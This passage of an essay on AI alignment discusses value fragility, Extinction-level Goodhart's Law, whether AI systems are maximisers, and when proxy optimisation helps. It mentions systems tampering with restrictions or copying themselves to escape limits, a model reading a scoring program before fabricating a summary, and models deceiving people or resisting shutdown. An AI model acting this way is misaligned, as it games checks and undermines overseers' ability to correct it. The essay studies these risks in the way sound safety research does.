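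One reply is that an optimiser searches for the highest score, not a typical example, so the right comparison is the image that a face detector rates as most face-like. A commenter on Grace's essay similarly expects a maximiser to find and exploit "bugs" in its model of human morality.

The earlier image-classifier experiments support both sides, since the search produced static in one case and recognisable pictures in the other. Grace is probably right about a system that uses its learned values to produce something typical. The reply is stronger when a system searches widely for the highest score, so the disagreement partly depends on whether advanced systems will search this way.

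Grace also argues that a small error could be serious if a system suddenly takes over the world and keeps its values for ever. If AI gains influence gradually, people can modify it and build better versions, so the outcome depends on whether they correct errors faster than AI gains influence.

The faster AI's share of important decisions grows, the less time people have to correct its values. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI makes 1 per cent of these decisions, 10 per cent of its values are wrong, and people halve that error every two years. If AI's share doubles every year, it reaches half after about 5.6 years, when the error is down to 1.4 per cent. If its share doubles every month, it reaches half in under six months, when the error is still 8.5 per cent.

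Grace points out that people already live with companies, political movements and individuals whose aims differ from those of society as a whole, and that laws and social pressure keep most of them in check. She finds even this alarming, but it isn't obvious to her that AI would be worse. The comparison supports her case only where people can see what has gone wrong, and they could miss an error if the happiness score kept rising. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* raises a related worry about systems that developers align once, using human feedback, and then deploy without further correction.

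### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

A more extreme version of the fragility claim is that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if a system pursued it hard enough. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) call this *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* in *Extinction Risks from AI*. They ask what kind of model could help determine whether it is true, but take no position themselves.

They call their formulation the *weak version*, because it describes only what happens when a goal is "pursued to the extreme". A related post, *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, contrasts it with a *uniform version*, in which a single level of optimisation power is dangerous for virtually every goal. Suppose one goal becomes deadly at level 10, another at level 100, another at level 1,000, and so on without end. The weak version is true in this case because every goal is deadly at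 some level, but the uniform version is false because most goals are still safe at any given level.

A *quantitative version* would estimate how much optimisation it takes to cause disaster, and how that amount depends on the goal. Anyone deciding whether to build a particular system would need that estimate. The weak version could be true even if no machine ever came close to a dangerous level of optimisation.

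The "happy people" examples are mostly evidence about extreme optimisation, so they bear mainly on the weak version, and they support even that only in part. For instance, a world filled with minds that need fewer resources than humans do might contain no humans, but everyone in a bliss loop is still alive.

Kovarik and colleagues set out a typical argument for the law. People can't state their values perfectly because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics. A system with a wrong goal has a reason to use almost everything around it as a resource, including many things people need to survive. A sufficiently powerful system can find ways round restrictions meant to stop it.

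To test this argument, a model has to include what the argument is about. They compare it to a debate over whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stays still can't settle the matter, however precise it is in other ways. They list four requirements for a model of AI:

- The things people care about can't be basic parts of the model. If the system has two actions labelled "help" and "harm", nobody can define harm slightly wrongly.
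- The system must be able to change or take apart almost anything.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction. Crashing a boat in a racing game isn't enough.
- The system must have at least one way round its restrictions. It might use other agents, copy itself, tamper with the restrictions or exploit effects that its designers don't know about.

The model must also be a serious attempt to represent reality. To prove anything with it, experts must be able to find nearly optimal strategies and show that they are nearly optimal.

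By these standards, the small worlds described earlier can't test the whole argument. Karwowski and colleagues wrote the true reward directly into their grids, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell made community wellbeing one of the four attributes in their recommender example. A system's behaviour in such a world neither confirms nor refutes the extinction claim. The real world meets all the requirements except the last, because nobody can work out the optimal strategies for it. Experiments with more powerful systems would be more informative, but they would also increase any danger. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk of extinction, even if it is real.

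Researchers may be able to test parts of the argument separately. Gao and colleagues' experiments, for example, test whether a learned score stops tracking its target when it is optimised hard, but they don't model extinction. People who fear extinction and people who dismiss it should both be cautious about treating toy-model results as evidence for the whole claim.

### Are current systems maximisers?

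Another objection is that the systems people build don't maximise a stated goal at all. The AI researcher Alex Turner made a well-known version of this argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that a system trained by reinforcement learning doesn't automatically pursue reward. Training uses the reward to strengthen whatever led to the rewarded behaviour. A child who gets sweets for tidying up might come to want sweets, but might also come to like a tidy room or just get into the habit of tidying. Similarly, a model rewarded for making people happy needn't end up with the goal of maximising that reward.

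Yudkowsky has argued that powerful systems will behave as if they were maximising a single utility function, because otherwise they would waste resources. A system that preferred an apple to a pear, a pear to a plum and a plum to an apple might pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with and less money. Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, doubts that this argument tells us much about real systems. Even if such inconsistencies waste resources, the loss might be small. He observes that charm and energy seem to matter far more for people's success than avoiding every series of losing trades.

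Carlsmith's essay replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. He wrote the essay shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, though he speaks only for himself. For the sake of argument, he accepts that value is fragile when a system pursues a slightly wrong long-term goal extremely hard. But he denies that developers need to build systems with such goals. He would rather they built systems that follow instructions safely, which mostly requires them to reject harmful actions.

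A system can follow a rule or an instruction without maximising anything. An agent that refuses to lie checks whether what it is about to say is a lie. It may refuse even if telling one lie now would prevent it from telling five later, whereas an agent that minimised its total number of lies would tell that one lie. Similarly, a system can follow an instruction to shut down even though it won't be able to follow any instructions afterwards.

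Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train many models to complete long tasks as agents, which weakens the objection in some ways. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests, such training made models exploit the scoring more often. Turner's account can explain this, since the training may only have strengthened habits that help to pass checks. But the model that read the scoring program before making up a summary looks more like it was aiming at the score than following a fixed habit.

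Aiming at a score during a task is very different from wanting to maximise it across the whole world for ever. Carlsmith notes that companies will want some systems to pursue results over years, but have no obvious commercial reason to want one that plans for all future galaxies. He also notes that when current models deceive people or resist shutdown, they mostly seem to do so for recognisable reasons, such as completing the task, though he adds that this could change fast.

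He does expect trouble when a system has to pursue a long-term result while obeying limits. A system told to make money without breaking the law has a reason to look for harmful methods that are only just legal, which is another example of the nearest unblocked strategy. The more strongly a system pursues results, the more robust its obedience to the limits has to be.

The objection also applies only to models, not to the people who choose between them. A company that compares thousands of versions and releases the one with the highest approval rating is optimising for approval, even if none of the versions does so itself.

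### When a proxy is worth using

None of this implies that people should stop using proxies. We often can't measure everything we care about, and Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, notes that a simple measure can help us make decisions when the true goal is too complicated to use. He argues that whether maximising a proxy does harm depends partly on how good things are to begin with.

In his example, people care equally about happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, so the true value is *x* + *y*. Neither can go below zero, and limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A maximiser that counts only happiness ends up with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That is worse than starting with 3 of each, a total of 6, but slightly better than starting with 2 of each, a total of 4, so even complete optimisation of this proxy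 can be better than doing nothing.

Stopping early can be much better, as in the earlier budget example. If happiness and beauty both start at 2, the optimiser can raise happiness to 4 before it has to give up any beauty, for a total of 6.

Neth also compares the loss from using a proxy with the loss from avoiding it. In this example, maximising happiness leads to a world about 2.4 points below the best possible one. If people would lose more than that by finding and pursuing the true goal, they would do better to maximise the proxy.

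He then gives a condition under which full optimisation is sure to leave people worse off than they are now. The proxy must omit something that people currently have, and losing it completely must make the world worse than it is today, whatever they gained in return. Unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, this doesn't require that things could become bad without limit. Many people would say that freedom meets the condition for a happiness score, though a strict hedonist would disagree.

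The condition concerns only where optimisation ends. Neth doesn't show how soon the harm begins, and he sets aside the dispute over whether AI systems are maximisers. In public policy, he finds it plausible that people could use a proxy until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better one. With an AI system, they would also need to be able to switch it off.

To follow this advice, people have to know whether true value is rising or falling, and why. A government that stopped a happiness programme when people's lives got worse might be reacting to a recession that the programme did not cause. If the programme slowly weakened friendships, the government might not find out for ten years.
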